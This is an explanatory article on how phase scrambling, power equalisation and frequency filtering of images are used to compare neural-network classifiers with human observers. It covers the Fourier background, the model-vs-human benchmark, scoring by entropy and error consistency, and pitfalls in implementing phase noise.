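# Spectral manipulations as probes of image classifiers: phase scrambling, power equalisation, and high- and low-pass filtering

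## Fourier amplitude and phase in an image

Every digital image is a sum of sinusoidal patterns, which are stripes that shade smoothly from light to dark and back, at many widths and in many directions. Each pattern has a spatial frequency (the number of light-dark cycles across the image), an amplitude (its strength) and a phase (its position). A spectral manipulation alters the amplitudes or the phases and then reconstructs the image. Researchers use such manipulations to test image classifiers, which are programs, today almost always neural networks, that assign a picture to one of a fixed set of classes such as bird or truck. They show the classifier the altered pictures, often show the same pictures to people, and take the loss of accuracy as evidence about what the classifier relies on. The strength of that evidence depends first on what each manipulation removes from an image and what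 it leaves in place.

*Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) compares people with three neural networks under twelve kinds of distortion, each illustrated with the same photograph of a bird. Four of the distortions are spectral. Phase noise shifts each sinusoid in the image by a random amount without changing its amplitude. At the maximum noise level, the bird is no longer visible, leaving a cloudy texture with the original mixture of coarse and fine patterns. If a classifier still beats chance on such images, that mixture alone must carry some information about the class. Power equalisation keeps each sinusoid's position but replaces its amplitude with the average over the whole set of images. The bird's outline survives, and the classifier's accuracy shows whether it needed the image's own amplitudes.

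The other two versions divide the photograph by scale. A low-pass filter keeps the wide patterns and weakens the narrow ones, which blurs the bird. Accuracy on the blurred image indicates how far coarse layout is enough for classification. A high-pass filter keeps the narrow patterns, leaving edges and fine detail on a grey background without the broad areas of light and dark. This tests whether the classifier can classify the image from those edges and details.

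### The two-dimensional transform

Let $f(x,y)$ be the grey value at column $x$ and row $y$ of an image $N$ pixels wide and $N$ pixels high. Its two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform is

$$F(u,v) = \sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} f(x,y)\, e^{-2\pi i (ux+vy)/N}$$

For each pair of whole numbers $(u,v)$, the formula multiplies the image, pixel by pixel, by a wave that completes $u$ cycles from left to right and $v$ cycles from top to bottom, and adds up the products. The exponential combines a cosine and a sine, so $F(u,v)$ is a complex number whose real part measures how well the image matches the cosine and whose imaginary part measures how well it matches the sine. The length of $F(u,v)$, written $|F(u,v)|$, is the amplitude of the component, and its angle is the phase. Fleet and Jepson (2005), in *Notes on Fourier Analysis*, define the amplitude spectrum as amplitude plotted against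 frequency and the phase spectrum as phase plotted against frequency. The power spectrum is the square of the amplitude spectrum.

The inverse transform adds the waves up again:

$$f(x,y) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u=0}^{N-1}\sum_{v=0}^{N-1} F(u,v)\, e^{2\pi i (ux+vy)/N}$$

The Fourier transform is a change of coordinates, so its inverse recovers every pixel exactly from the amplitudes and phases. To phase-scramble or power-equalise an image, a researcher computes its transform $F$, splits it into amplitudes and phases, replaces the phases or the amplitudes respectively, recombines them and applies the inverse.

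The networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested take images of 224 by 224 pixels. In such an image the component $(8,0)$ is a set of vertical stripes with 8 cycles across the width, one every 28 pixels. The fastest horizontal frequency is 112, where light and dark alternate from one pixel to the next. Nothing faster fits on the grid: a wave of 113 cycles has the same values at the pixels as a wave of 111 cycles with its phase reversed. For this reason the entries that a program stores under $u = 113$ to $223$ are really the negative frequencies $-111$ to $-1$, and $u = 223$, the last in the array, is among the slowest waves of all. (Most programs offer a function that moves frequency zero to the centre of the array, which makes the layout easier to read.)

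Waves can also run at an angle. Brayer shows a cosine pattern with 4 cycles horizontally and 16 vertically; its frequency along its own direction is $\sqrt{4^2+16^2}$, or about 16.5 cycles per image. The same formula gives about 158 cycles per image at the corners of a 224-pixel image's spectrum, compared with a maximum of 112 along the axes. A filter whose cutoff depends on distance from zero frequency therefore treats the corners as the highest frequencies.

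### Paired components, mean brightness and total power

Because pixel values are real numbers, the component at $(-u,-v)$ always has the same amplitude as the one at $(u,v)$ and the opposite phase. This property, called conjugate symmetry, is why a single grating appears in a plot of the amplitude spectrum as two dots, one on each side of the centre. When the inverse transform adds the two components, their imaginary parts cancel, leaving a real wave.

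Because of this symmetry, the spectrum of a 224 × 224-pixel image has 50,176 free real numbers, one per pixel, even though it has 50,176 complex components. Of these components, 50,172 form 25,086 pairs, each with one free amplitude and one free phase. The remaining four are their own partners and must be real. Any change to the phases must preserve the symmetry, so a shift of $+\delta$ at one frequency requires a shift of $-\delta$ at its partner. If the two shifts are unrelated, the inverse transform returns complex values, and discarding their imaginary part changes the amplitudes that the procedure was supposed to preserve.

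One of the four unpaired components is the zero-frequency term. The wave at $(0,0)$ is constant, so $F(0,0)$ is the sum of all pixel values, or $N^2$ times the mean brightness. The test images of Geirhos and colleagues had a mean grey value of about 0.442 on a scale from 0 to 1, so their zero-frequency term averaged about 22,200. A strict high-pass filter removes this term, which pushes roughly half the pixels below zero, so the researcher has to add a grey level back before displaying the image.

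Total power is the same in pixels and in frequencies, up to the constant in the inverse formula:

$$\sum_{x,y} f(x,y)^2 = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v} |F(u,v)|^2$$

By Parseval's theorem, the sum of the squared pixel values in an image is proportional to the sum of its squared Fourier amplitudes. Fleet and Jepson derive this from the fact that the transform is, apart from scaling, a rotation of the coordinate axes, and rotations preserve the length of a vector. Without the zero-frequency term, the sum of squared amplitudes is proportional to the variance of the pixel values, a common measure of contrast. Phase scrambling keeps the amplitudes fixed, so it changes neither the mean brightness of an image nor its overall contrast, unless some new pixel values fall outside the displayable range and the program has to clip them. Filtering removes power, so it can change either.

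### What the power spectrum leaves out

Suppose someone wants to know how similar two pixels tend to be when one lies ten columns to the right of the other. The natural measure is the product of the two values, averaged over all positions in the image (with the right edge wrapping round to the left). To compute it for every displacement at once, one compares the image with shifted copies of itself. A shift changes only the phases, and in the comparison each component meets its own conjugate, so the original phases cancel and only $|F(u,v)|^2$ is left:

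$$\sum_{x,y} f(x,y)\,f(x+a,\,y+b) = \frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{u,v} |F(u,v)|^2\, e^{2\pi i (ua+vb)/N}$$

The power spectrum contains the same information as the complete table of these pair correlations, so it determines only how pairs of pixels co-vary at each displacement.

An edge depends on the phases of its Fourier components as well as their amplitudes. Take a row of pixels that jumps from dark to light and, half a row later, back again. Its components are sine waves at frequencies 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, with amplitudes in the proportion 1, 1/3, 1/5, 1/7, and they produce a sharp jump because they all rise through zero at the same point. If the same waves are shifted to random positions, they add up to an irregular wavy line with no jump, but its pair correlations are identical to those of the edge. Contours, corners and the placement of one object beside another in a photograph also depend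 on phases lining up across many frequencies.

Edges have some effect on the amplitude spectrum. A straight edge is made up of gratings that vary in the direction across it. Lecture slides from the University of Toronto point out that this is partly why photographs of man-made scenes have high amplitudes along the horizontal and vertical axes of the spectrum. Photographs of a building and a meadow may therefore differ in their amplitude spectra, but the positions of the building's windows depend on phase.

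### The 1/f spectrum of natural images

In ordinary photographs, amplitude usually falls roughly in inverse proportion to frequency ($1/f$), so power falls roughly in inverse proportion to the square of frequency. Field (1987), in *Relations between the statistics of natural images and the response properties of cortical cells*, argued that one can judge a scheme for coding images only against the images it is likely to be used on, and compared several schemes on pictures of trees, rocks and bushes. Geirhos and colleagues found the same $1/f$ shape when they averaged the amplitude spectra of their test images, which came from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

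In an image with a $1/f$ amplitude spectrum, a component at 8 cycles per image has 14 times the amplitude of one at 112, and 196 times the power. But there are far more components between 56 and 112 cycles than between 4 and 8, so each doubling of frequency contains about the same total power. In a 224-pixel image, a little under half of the contrast power is at 8 cycles per image or below, in about 200 of the 50,176 components. Because so much of the power is at low frequencies, neighbouring pixels have similar values.

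A high-pass filtered photograph is faint as well as sharp-edged, because most of its contrast was in the low frequencies that the filter removed. Setting all amplitudes to the same value (spectral flattening) greatly boosts the high frequencies relative to the low ones. In both cases, the image differs from the classifier's training photographs in more ways than the researcher intended.

### Oppenheim and Lim's exchange of phases

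*The Importance of Phase in Signals* (Oppenheim and Lim, 1981) contains the best-known demonstration that phase matters for recognition. Oppenheim and Lim combined the Fourier phases of one photograph with the amplitudes of another, and vice versa. Each hybrid looks like the photograph that supplied its phases.

Oppenheim and Lim also reconstructed images from amplitude or phase alone. An image with the right amplitudes and all phases set to zero has none of the recognisable features of the original. The earlier paper *Phase in Speech and Picture* (Oppenheim, Lim, Kopec and colleagues, 1979) describes it as a small bright region on a dark background. An image with the right phases and constant amplitudes resembles a high-pass filtered photograph with added noise, and much of the original is easy to make out. The result looked more natural when Oppenheim and Lim replaced the constant with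 the average amplitudes of five unrelated pictures, which is effectively power equalisation.

Oppenheim and Lim offer two informal explanations for why phase-only reconstructions stay intelligible. The first is that moving a picture changes its phases but not its amplitudes, so phase plausibly records where things are, and recognising a picture depends heavily on the positions of its lines and points. The second is that making the amplitudes constant emphasises high frequencies, and therefore edges, without moving anything. They acknowledge that neither explanation is complete and give counterexamples. Making the amplitudes constant turns any signal whose phases are all zero into a single spike, and it removes the resonances that identify a steady vowel. They propose that phase-only reconstruction stays intelligible when the amplitude spectrum is "sufficiently smooth", which it is for most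 photographs.

If nearly all photographs have amplitudes close to $1/f$, swapping amplitudes between two of them changes little, while their phases have almost nothing in common, so the hybrid was always likely to resemble the photograph that supplied its phase. The demonstration also uses the transform of a whole image and relies on a few pictures that the reader judges by eye. Oppenheim and Lim note that in speech, phase matters over a whole sentence but relatively little within short stretches of sound. The result for human viewers also does not establish how a classifier responds to such hybrids. Researchers have since tried amplitude and phase swaps on networks, and *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations* (Yıldırım, 2026) applies the same exchange to their hidden layers.

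Amplitudes also carry information about an image's content. Uelwer, Hoffmann and Harmeling (2021), in *Non-Iterative Phase Retrieval With Cascaded Neural Networks*, note that random phases destroy an image completely, while random amplitudes leave it with cloud-like blemishes. They then train networks to reconstruct small images from their amplitudes alone. On handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, their best network reached a mean squared error of 0.0123, against 0.0441 for a standard algorithm that had learned nothing about digits. So a system that has learned a narrow family of images can infer a lot about which member of that family an amplitude spectrum came from. A classifier is a system of that kind, so we cannot assume that it ignores amplitudes just because people can do without them.

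The phases of a power-equalised image do not reveal the amplitudes that the researcher replaced, although someone who knows what such pictures usually look like could guess something about them. Oppenheim and Lim report that phase alone can determine an image up to overall scale, and after 50 rounds of an iterative procedure they recovered a 128-pixel picture from its phases that was visually indistinguishable from the original. But the theorem behind this result requires the phases of a transform twice as large in each direction, computed after padding the image with zeros. Power equalisation preserves only the phases on the ordinary grid, where any set of amplitudes can go with any set of phases.

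### From demonstration to control

Vision scientists adopted these manipulations as controls. If people or neurons respond differently to two kinds of photograph, the cause might simply be a difference in brightness, contrast or the balance of coarse and fine patterns. Phase-scrambled copies match their originals in all three, so a response that remains after scrambling may well come from those properties, while one that disappears depends on something the scrambling destroyed. Power equalisation removes differences between amplitude spectra, so any difference in response that remains cannot depend on them.

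Researchers can vary how much phase structure remains in the control image by scrambling it only partially. *Advanced Image Representation*, a chapter of an online textbook from a scene perception laboratory, describes experiments that measure how much phase structure people need to name a scene as it gradually emerges from noise. Researchers also use scrambled pictures as masks, shown directly after an image to cut short its processing. Geirhos and colleagues showed people each picture for 200 milliseconds, then a patch of noise with a $1/f$ spectrum for another 200 milliseconds.

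## Setting up the test: images, scores and human observers

Most tests that compare people with networks on spectrally altered images follow the design of Geirhos and colleagues, whose twelve distortions include phase noise, power equalisation, and high- and low-pass filtering. Accuracy in these tests depends on the manipulation, but also on which answers the experimenters allowed, how long people could look at each image, and how the images were displayed on the screen and fed to the network.

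### Sixteen classes and 200 milliseconds

Standard ImageNet networks sort images into 1,000 classes, including over a hundred dog breeds that most people would just call "dog". Geirhos and colleagues therefore gave people and networks the same 16 everyday classes: five animals (dog, cat, bird, bear and elephant), five vehicles (car, truck, bicycle, boat and airplane) and six household objects (chair, bottle, knife, oven, clock and keyboard). They assigned ImageNet classes to these 16 with WordNet, a database that arranges nouns into categories and subcategories. For each picture, they added up a network's probabilities for the ImageNet classes within each everyday class, ignored the ImageNet classes that belonged to none, and took the everyday class with the largest sum as the network's answer.

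Summing favours headings with many members. A network that spread its probability evenly over the 227 ImageNet classes covered by the 16 headings would always answer "dog", the heading with the most members. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) uses a later version of the test that averages the probabilities under each heading instead. ImageNet has roughly equal numbers of training pictures per class, so a network trained on it has in effect learned that dogs are very common. Averaging corrects for this by treating all 16 headings as equally likely, as they are in the test.

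In each trial an observer in a dark room looked at a small square for 300 milliseconds, then at the picture and the noise mask for 200 milliseconds each, and then had 1.5 seconds to click on one of 16 icons. A missed click counted as an error, which happened in about 2% of trials. The short exposure and the mask are there because these networks process an image in a single pass from input to output, whereas the brain has many feedback connections. Cutting the viewing time short limits what feedback can contribute. Human accuracy in these experiments is therefore accuracy at a glance, and people might do better with more time. (The pictures covered 3 degrees of the visual field, so one cycle per image is a third of a cycle per degree, the unit that vision scientists normally use.)

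Other designs deliberately allow feedback processing. *Seeing eye-to-eye?* (van Dyck and Gruber, 2020) tested 65 people online with no mask and no time limit. The people and networks first learned seven kinds of primate from 15 pictures of each, then classified twisted or tinted pictures. People got a median of 74% right, and the three networks got between 46% and 52%. That gap includes any advantage people gain from looking longer and from learning quickly from a few examples, so we cannot compare it directly with a gap measured at 200 milliseconds.

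Six people, including one author, took part in each of the four spectral experiments of 2018. Each completed 1,120 or 1,280 trials and never saw the same picture twice within an experiment. Vision scientists often test a few practised observers many times, because control over the screen, timing and viewing distance matters more than a large sample. The three networks were VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152, all trained on ImageNet. The test pictures came from ImageNet's training set, so the networks had already learned from the undistorted versions. This probably raises their accuracy on the originals and makes the drop after a manipulation look somewhat larger than it would with new photographs.

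### The model-vs-human benchmark

In 2018 each observer saw a different random selection of pictures, which was enough to compare accuracies but not to check whether two observers failed on the same picture. For the 2021 paper, Geirhos and colleagues repeated the twelve experiments and showed identical pictures to four people in each of the spectral experiments. They added five datasets, including sketches, silhouettes and outlines, and published everything as a benchmark called model-vs-human, with 17 datasets, 85,120 trials from 90 observers, and results for 52 models. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) uses the benchmark as its test of how well models generalise.

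The benchmark's overall scores exclude the undistorted condition of each distortion and every level at which people average below 20% correct, because comparing a model's errors with random guesses reveals little. For phase noise, that leaves the widths from 30 to 120 degrees. Full scrambling is excluded, so the overall score is not evidence of what a model does with amplitudes alone. Power equalisation contributes a single condition.

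### Preparing the images

All four spectral experiments used greyscale pictures, with the single grey channel copied into the networks' three colour input channels. Converting to grey slightly lowers accuracy. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues, 2017), an early version of the 2018 study, measured an average loss of 4.8% for networks and 1.9% for people. The right baseline for a manipulated grey picture is therefore the grey original. Anyone who keeps the colour has to alter three transforms per picture and decide whether to apply the same phase shifts to all three.

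**Size.** Shrinking a picture removes its highest frequencies, so it acts as a low-pass filter. Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026), in *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, trace one model's unusually human-like scores to such a step. Cropping changes frequencies measured in cycles per image, so a pattern with 8 cycles across 256 pixels has 7 across the central 224. A picture that is power-equalised at 256 pixels and then cropped therefore no longer has exactly the target spectrum. In their first experiments, Geirhos and colleagues showed people 256-pixel pictures and gave networks the central 224 pixels. In the spectral experiments, they reduced every picture to 224 pixels for both people and networks. It is safest to resize pictures before manipulating them and to switch off any resizing or cropping in the network's input pipeline, where it is often the default.

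**Clipping** pixel values to the displayable range adds components at frequencies the researcher did not manipulate. This hardly mattered for the spectral manipulations in the 2018 experiments, where clipping affected 0.038% of pixels under phase noise, 0.013% under power equalisation and less than 0.001% under filtering. The strongest pixel noise in those experiments pushed 44% of pixels out of range. The clipping rate is easy to compute, and if a test does not report it, readers cannot tell how closely the images the network received match the stated manipulation.

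**File format.** JPEG compression rounds off the frequency components of small image blocks, usually most coarsely at high frequencies. Geirhos and colleagues found that the format had no noteworthy effect for several distortions, but at reduced contrast both networks and people did better with lossless PNG (by 2.7% for people). They used PNG for all the spectral experiments.

**Number of classes.** Mistaking one terrier breed for another is an error in a 1,000-class test but a correct answer in a 16-class test, where both breeds belong to the same class. A filter that removes fur texture may make the breeds hard to tell apart while leaving the animal recognisable as a dog. The same network's accuracy on the same images can therefore fall steeply with 1,000 classes and only slightly with 16, so accuracies from the two kinds of test are not directly comparable.

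Phase noise had seven strength levels, each filter had eight, and power equalisation was either on or off. Using more levels shows more precisely where accuracy begins to fall, but leaves fewer trials at each level when the total is fixed. Each observer saw 160 pictures per level of phase noise and 560 per condition of power equalisation. If the true accuracy is 50%, chance variation in one person's result is about 8 percentage points either way for phase noise and 4 for power equalisation.

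The levels of different distortions also have no common scale, so a phase-noise width of 90 degrees can't be compared in any obvious way with a blur of 7 pixels. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, suggest placing every condition on a scale of human difficulty. They convert accuracies to log-odds, take the difference between the means for distorted and undistorted pictures, and divide by the standard deviation among people on the undistorted ones. People were reliably above chance in 54 of the benchmark's 65 distorted conditions. Confusions between classes were more similar across conditions of similar difficulty than across conditions of the same distortion type, which is a good reason not to average all levels of a distortion into one number.

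### Accuracy, chance and relative accuracy

Raw accuracy is the share of pictures that an observer or network classifies correctly. With 16 classes and equally many pictures of each, chance is 1/16, or 6.25%, and this holds for any way of answering that ignores the picture. Suppose someone answers class $i$ with probability $q_i$ whatever the picture shows. The expected accuracy is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{16} \frac{1}{16}\, q_i = \frac{1}{16}$$

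because the $q_i$ add up to 1. Random clicking and saying "dog" to everything give the same result. If a third of the pictures showed dogs, the second strategy would get 33%, which is why the balance matters. Over 160 pictures chance produces 10 correct answers on average, and it takes about 16 (10%) before guessing becomes an unlikely explanation at the usual 5% level.

Relative accuracy is a classifier's accuracy on the manipulated pictures divided by its accuracy on the originals. The 2017 results for added pixel noise show why this measure can be useful. VGG-16, an older network, fell from 89.9% to 44.0%, while people fell from 80.5% to 75.1%. People started lower but kept 93% of their accuracy, while the network kept 49%. However, guessing does not score zero (for a network that starts at 90%, pure chance gives 0.07), and an inflated baseline, such as accuracy measured on pictures used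 in training, lowers the ratio. It makes sense to report both accuracies alongside it.

### Entropy of the responses

Accuracy cannot tell a classifier that guesses all over the place from one that is stuck on a single answer. The entropy of the responses can. If $p_i$ is the share of answers that name class $i$, then

$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{16} p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Response entropy is 4 bits, its maximum, when all 16 classes are used equally, 1 bit when responses are split evenly between two classes, and 0 when every response is the same. In the 2017 experiments, AlexNet and GoogLeNet came close to 0 bits under strong pixel noise because both classified almost every image as "bottle". People's responses stayed much closer to an even spread. Geirhos and colleagues compute the entropy for each person and then average, since pooling the responses of one observer who favours cats with those of another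 who favours trucks would hide both biases.

Under phase noise, ResNet-152 answered mostly "dog" or "bird". Both headings contain many ImageNet classes, and the 2018 study summed the probabilities of the classes under each heading, so the scoring rule may have contributed. It cannot fully explain the preference, because the same network settled on "bottle", a heading with few classes, under strong pixel noise. In the same study, the frequency of the classes in training did not fully explain these preferences either.

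A collapse like this changes what an accuracy drop means. A network that labels every scrambled picture "dog" scores 6.25%, but its probabilities for "car" may still be a little higher on scrambled cars than on scrambled cats. The accuracy then reflects a shift toward one label as well as lost information, and only the full set of probabilities can separate the two. Drawing answers at random from the network's probabilities spreads them across labels but does not help. When Geirhos and colleagues did this with ResNet-50 until its entropy matched that of people at one noise level, its accuracy fell below 10%, against 75% for people.

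### Error consistency

Two observers can have the same accuracy and fail on entirely different pictures. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed error consistency to measure this. Let $c_{obs}$ be the share of pictures on which two observers are both right or both wrong. If their accuracies are $p_1$ and $p_2$ and their errors are independent, the expected share is

$$c_{exp} = p_1 p_2 + (1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

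and error consistency is Cohen's kappa, the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{obs} - c_{exp}}{1 - c_{exp}}$$

Suppose a person classifies 120 of 160 pictures correctly (75%) and a network 96 (60%), with both right on 80 and both wrong on 24. They agree on 104 pictures, so $c_{obs} = 0.65$. If their errors were independent, the expected agreement would be $0.75 \times 0.60 + 0.25 \times 0.40 = 0.55$. This gives $\kappa = (0.65 - 0.55)/(1 - 0.55) \approx 0.22$. The calculation uses only whether each answer is right or wrong, so if the person mistakes a blurred bear for a dog and the network mistakes it for an oven, that counts as agreement.

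The difference in accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can be. In the example, $\kappa$ is highest when the network is right only on pictures the person also gets right. They then agree on 136 pictures, and $\kappa$ is 0.67. If one observer makes no errors and the other makes some, $\kappa$ is exactly 0. Klein, Meyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* that many of the benchmark's comparisons between people and models involve large differences in accuracy, while those between two people mostly do not. We should therefore expect some of the gap between human-human and human-model consistency from accuracy alone.

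They also interpret $\kappa$ as a rate of copying. If the network copies the person's outcome (right or wrong) on some fraction of pictures and is otherwise independent, that fraction equals $\kappa$ when the two are equally accurate. When their accuracies differ, $\kappa$ has to be corrected to give the fraction, which is about 27% in the example.

The larger practical problem is noise, which Klein and colleagues estimate by drawing the same number of pictures from the data with replacement, recomputing $\kappa$, and repeating this many times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval. For the example above, it runs from roughly 0.07 to 0.37. Even with 400 trials it can be 0.2 wide, about as large as the difference between people and machines that the benchmark set out to measure. When they applied the method to the 52 models, they still found that people agree with each other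 more than any model agrees with people. The ranking of the models was less certain, because each model's interval overlapped its neighbour's. Intervals for a single distortion can be wider still, as Klein and colleagues illustrate with phase scrambling. They recommend at least 1,000 trials per classifier and an accuracy of around 75%, never above 90%. Showing that one network's errors on phase-scrambled pictures are more human-like than another's therefore requires far more data than the 160 pictures at each level.

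### Shape bias

The test for shape bias uses a separate set of 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, for example a cat with elephant skin. The score is the share of shape answers ("cat") among answers that name either the shape or the texture. People score 0.96. Wolff and colleagues note that discarding all other answers is a weakness, because the score then doesn't measure accuracy. A network that gave 19 shape answers, one texture answer and 1,260 irrelevant ones would score 0.95.

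### Where current models stand

Large models now exceed average human accuracy on the benchmark, but they still differ from people in which pictures they get wrong. The table's figures for ResNet-50, Noisy Student and CLIP come from the 2021 benchmark paper, and the others come from Wolff and colleagues.

| | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|
| People (average) | 0.72 | 0.43 |
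| ResNet-50 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| Noisy Student (300 million images) | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| CLIP ViT-B (400 million images) | 0.71 | 0.28 |
| ViT-22B | 0.80 | 0.26 |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H-14 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| Imagen | 0.71 | 0.31 |

ResNet-50 is a standard network trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million pictures. Noisy Student gets far more pictures right than ResNet-50 but agrees slightly less with people about which ones are hard. By 2021 the best models beat people on 12 of the 17 datasets, including phase noise, power equalisation and high-pass filtering. Blurring the input raises OpenCLIP's consistency to 0.37 but reduces its accuracy somewhat.

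Wolff and colleagues calculated the highest error consistency that any set of answers could achieve on the benchmark at each accuracy. This limit peaks at 0.67, for a model that is right 67% of the time, and falls towards zero as accuracy approaches 100%, so a model much better than people must score low on consistency. But at the accuracies in the table, the models are still well below the limit, so it explains only part of the gap.

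*LAION-C* (2025) argues that blur and digital corruptions are so common on the web that older benchmarks no longer show web-trained models anything unfamiliar. Its replacement benchmark uses new distortions, and the best models often outperform the best human observers on these too. I expect phase-scrambled photographs to be much rarer online than blurred ones, so the objection probably applies more to low-pass filtering than to phase noise.

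High accuracy and human-like errors can occur together. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested 45 models on a different task, grouping visual elements into wholes. Thirty-four were more accurate than people, and four of those, led by Claude Opus 4.6, were also as consistent with people as people are with one another. The other 30 fell short, typically reaching 78% of that level.

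## Scrambling the phase

To scramble the phases of an image, the researcher chooses a noise width $w$ and shifts the phase of each frequency component by a random amount between $-w$ and $+w$ degrees. A width of 0 leaves the image unchanged. At a width of 180 degrees, every possible shift is equally likely, so the scrambled phases retain no information about the original ones.

The procedure has five steps:

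1. Compute the transform of the image and split it into amplitudes and phases.
2. For each pair of components $(u,v)$ and $(-u,-v)$, draw one shift $d$. Add $d$ to the phase of one member and subtract it from the phase of the other.
3. Leave the zero-frequency term alone, along with the three other components that have no partner.
4. Recombine amplitudes and phases, apply the inverse transform, and check that the imaginary part is no larger than rounding error.
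5. Clip pixel values that fall outside the displayable range, and count them.

Step 3 preserves the mean brightness. Rotating the zero-frequency term by $d$ and keeping the real part would multiply the mean by $\cos d$. A shift near 180 degrees would then turn a mean grey of 0.44 into about −0.44, and the picture would be nearly black after clipping. The other three unpaired components alternate from one pixel to the next and have almost no power in a photograph.

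The signs in step 2 will be right if the shifts come from the transform of an image of random numbers, because the numbers are real and their phases therefore come in opposite pairs. Users of PsychoPy, a program for running perception experiments, posted two scripts that work this way in the forum thread *Generate hp filtered phase randomized image*. For partial scrambling, one can multiply the phases of the noise by $w/180$ and add them to those of the picture, with the four unpaired shifts set to zero. The zero-frequency term is easy to forget. If the random numbers lie on both sides of zero, their sum is negative about half the time, which makes the phase at zero frequency 180 degrees. One of the two scripts draws its noise this way, but it does no harm there because the script also filters out the mean brightness.

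Each pixel of a fully scrambled picture is the sum of thousands of waves with random phases, so the pixel values roughly follow a bell curve, whose tails can fall outside the displayable range. Wichmann, Braun and Gegenfurtner (2006), in *Phase noise and the classification of natural images*, halved the contrast of every picture beforehand to avoid this.

### Four pixels, and what goes wrong with the signs

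Take a row of four pixels with the values (4, 0, 0, 0), a single bright spot on black. Each of its four components has amplitude 4 and phase 0. Frequencies 1 and 3 form a pair, because on a grid of four pixels frequency 3 is the same as −1. Shifting frequency 1 by +90 degrees and frequency 3 by −90 degrees gives the row

$$(2,\ -2,\ 2,\ 2)$$

Its transform again has amplitude 4 at every frequency. The pixels still add up to 4 and their squares to 16, so the mean and contrast are unchanged. But the image now has three equal pixels and a darker one instead of a single bright spot. A screen cannot show the value −2, and clipping it to 0 gives (2, 0, 2, 2), with amplitudes 6, 2, 2 and 2. This raises the mean brightness by half and halves the other amplitudes. Clipping also changes the mean brightness and amplitudes of a photograph, though usually by far less.

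If a programmer instead adds +90 degrees to both members of the pair, the inverse transform returns the complex values (2+2i, 0, 2−2i, 0), and keeping the real part leaves (2, 0, 2, 0). The amplitudes of this row are 4, 0, 4 and 0, so the pair has been removed rather than shifted. Adding +60 degrees to both members gives (3, 0, 1, 0). The pair has lost half its amplitude, and the bright spot is dimmer but in the same place.

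The general rule follows from adding two cosines. A pair of components with amplitude $A$ contributes a wave $2A\cos\alpha$ to the picture (leaving out the constant $1/N^2$), where $\alpha$ combines the position in the image with the phase. Shifting one member by $d_1$ and the other by $d_2$, then keeping the real part, gives

$$2A\,\cos\!\left(\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\alpha+\frac{d_1-d_2}{2}\right)$$

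Half the difference between the shifts moves the wave, and half their sum weakens it. Only opposite shifts leave the amplitude intact.

| Shifts of the two members | Effect on the phase | Amplitude multiplied by | Contrast power left at w = 90° | At w = 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $d$ and $-d$ | moves by $d$ | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| $d$ and $d$ | none, or a reversal if $d$ is beyond ±90° | $\lvert\cos d\rvert$ | 50% | 50% |
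| two unrelated shifts | moves by half their difference, with a reversal if the cosine is negative | $\lvert\cos\frac{d_1+d_2}{2}\rvert$ | 70% | 50% |

Equal shifts are the more misleading of the two errors. Up to a width of 90 degrees, they make the amplitudes noisy but leave every phase unchanged, so a classifier that copes well with the pictures will seem to tolerate phase noise that it never received. Comparing the amplitude spectra before and after the manipulation reveals either error.

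The best-known study is ambiguous on this point. In the 2018 supplement, Geirhos and colleagues write that they "added the same phase noise to both frequencies of each symmetric pair" so that the imaginary parts would cancel. Taken literally, this describes equal shifts, which would not cancel the imaginary parts. It could also mean one random number per pair, used with opposite signs, which is more likely given the stated purpose. The public repository, *Generalisation humans DNNs* by Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, includes the image-manipulation code, so anyone who wants to build on the images can check which shifts it uses by running it on one picture at a width of 90 degrees. Opposite shifts would leave the contrast unchanged, apart from clipping, while equal shifts would reduce it to about 71%.

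### How much of the original survives

A width of 90 degrees sounds like half of full scrambling, but the scale is not linear. Write one wave of the original as $A\cos\alpha$. A shift of $d$ turns it into

$$A\cos(\alpha+d) = \cos d\cdot A\cos\alpha \;-\; \sin d\cdot A\sin\alpha$$

The first term is the original wave, scaled by $\cos d$. The second is a wave a quarter cycle out of step with it. Since $d$ is as likely to be negative as positive, the second term averages to zero over many draws. The average of the first, with $w$ in radians, is

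$$\frac{1}{2w}\int_{-w}^{w}\cos t\,dt = \frac{\sin w}{w}$$

So on average a fraction $\sin(w)/w$ of each component stays in place. Scrambling doesn't change the component's total power, so the rest of the component is noise, which makes up the same share of the power at every frequency.

| Noise width | 30° | 60° | 90° | 120° | 150° | 180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving fraction of each component | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.19 | 0 |
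| Share of contrast power from the original | 91% | 68% | 41% | 17% | 4% | 0% |
| Share from noise | 9% | 32% | 59% | 83% | 96% | 100% |

A partly scrambled picture is therefore a fainter copy of the original under a layer of cloudy noise with a matching spectrum. Most of the change happens in the middle of the scale. The copy loses 9% of the original's power over the first 30 degrees and 51% between 60 and 120 degrees.

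These figures are averages over many draws. The correlation between a fully scrambled picture and its original is zero on average, but for a 224-pixel picture with a $1/f$ spectrum it typically differs from zero by about 0.07, because a few very low-frequency waves hold much of the power. If one of them lands near its old position, a trace of the coarse layout remains. Drawing new shifts for each picture averages this out. New shifts are also needed when training a classifier on scrambled pictures, because using the same shifts for every picture leaves the pixel-by-pixel distance between any two pictures unchanged, so the classifier could still learn to tell the classes apart.

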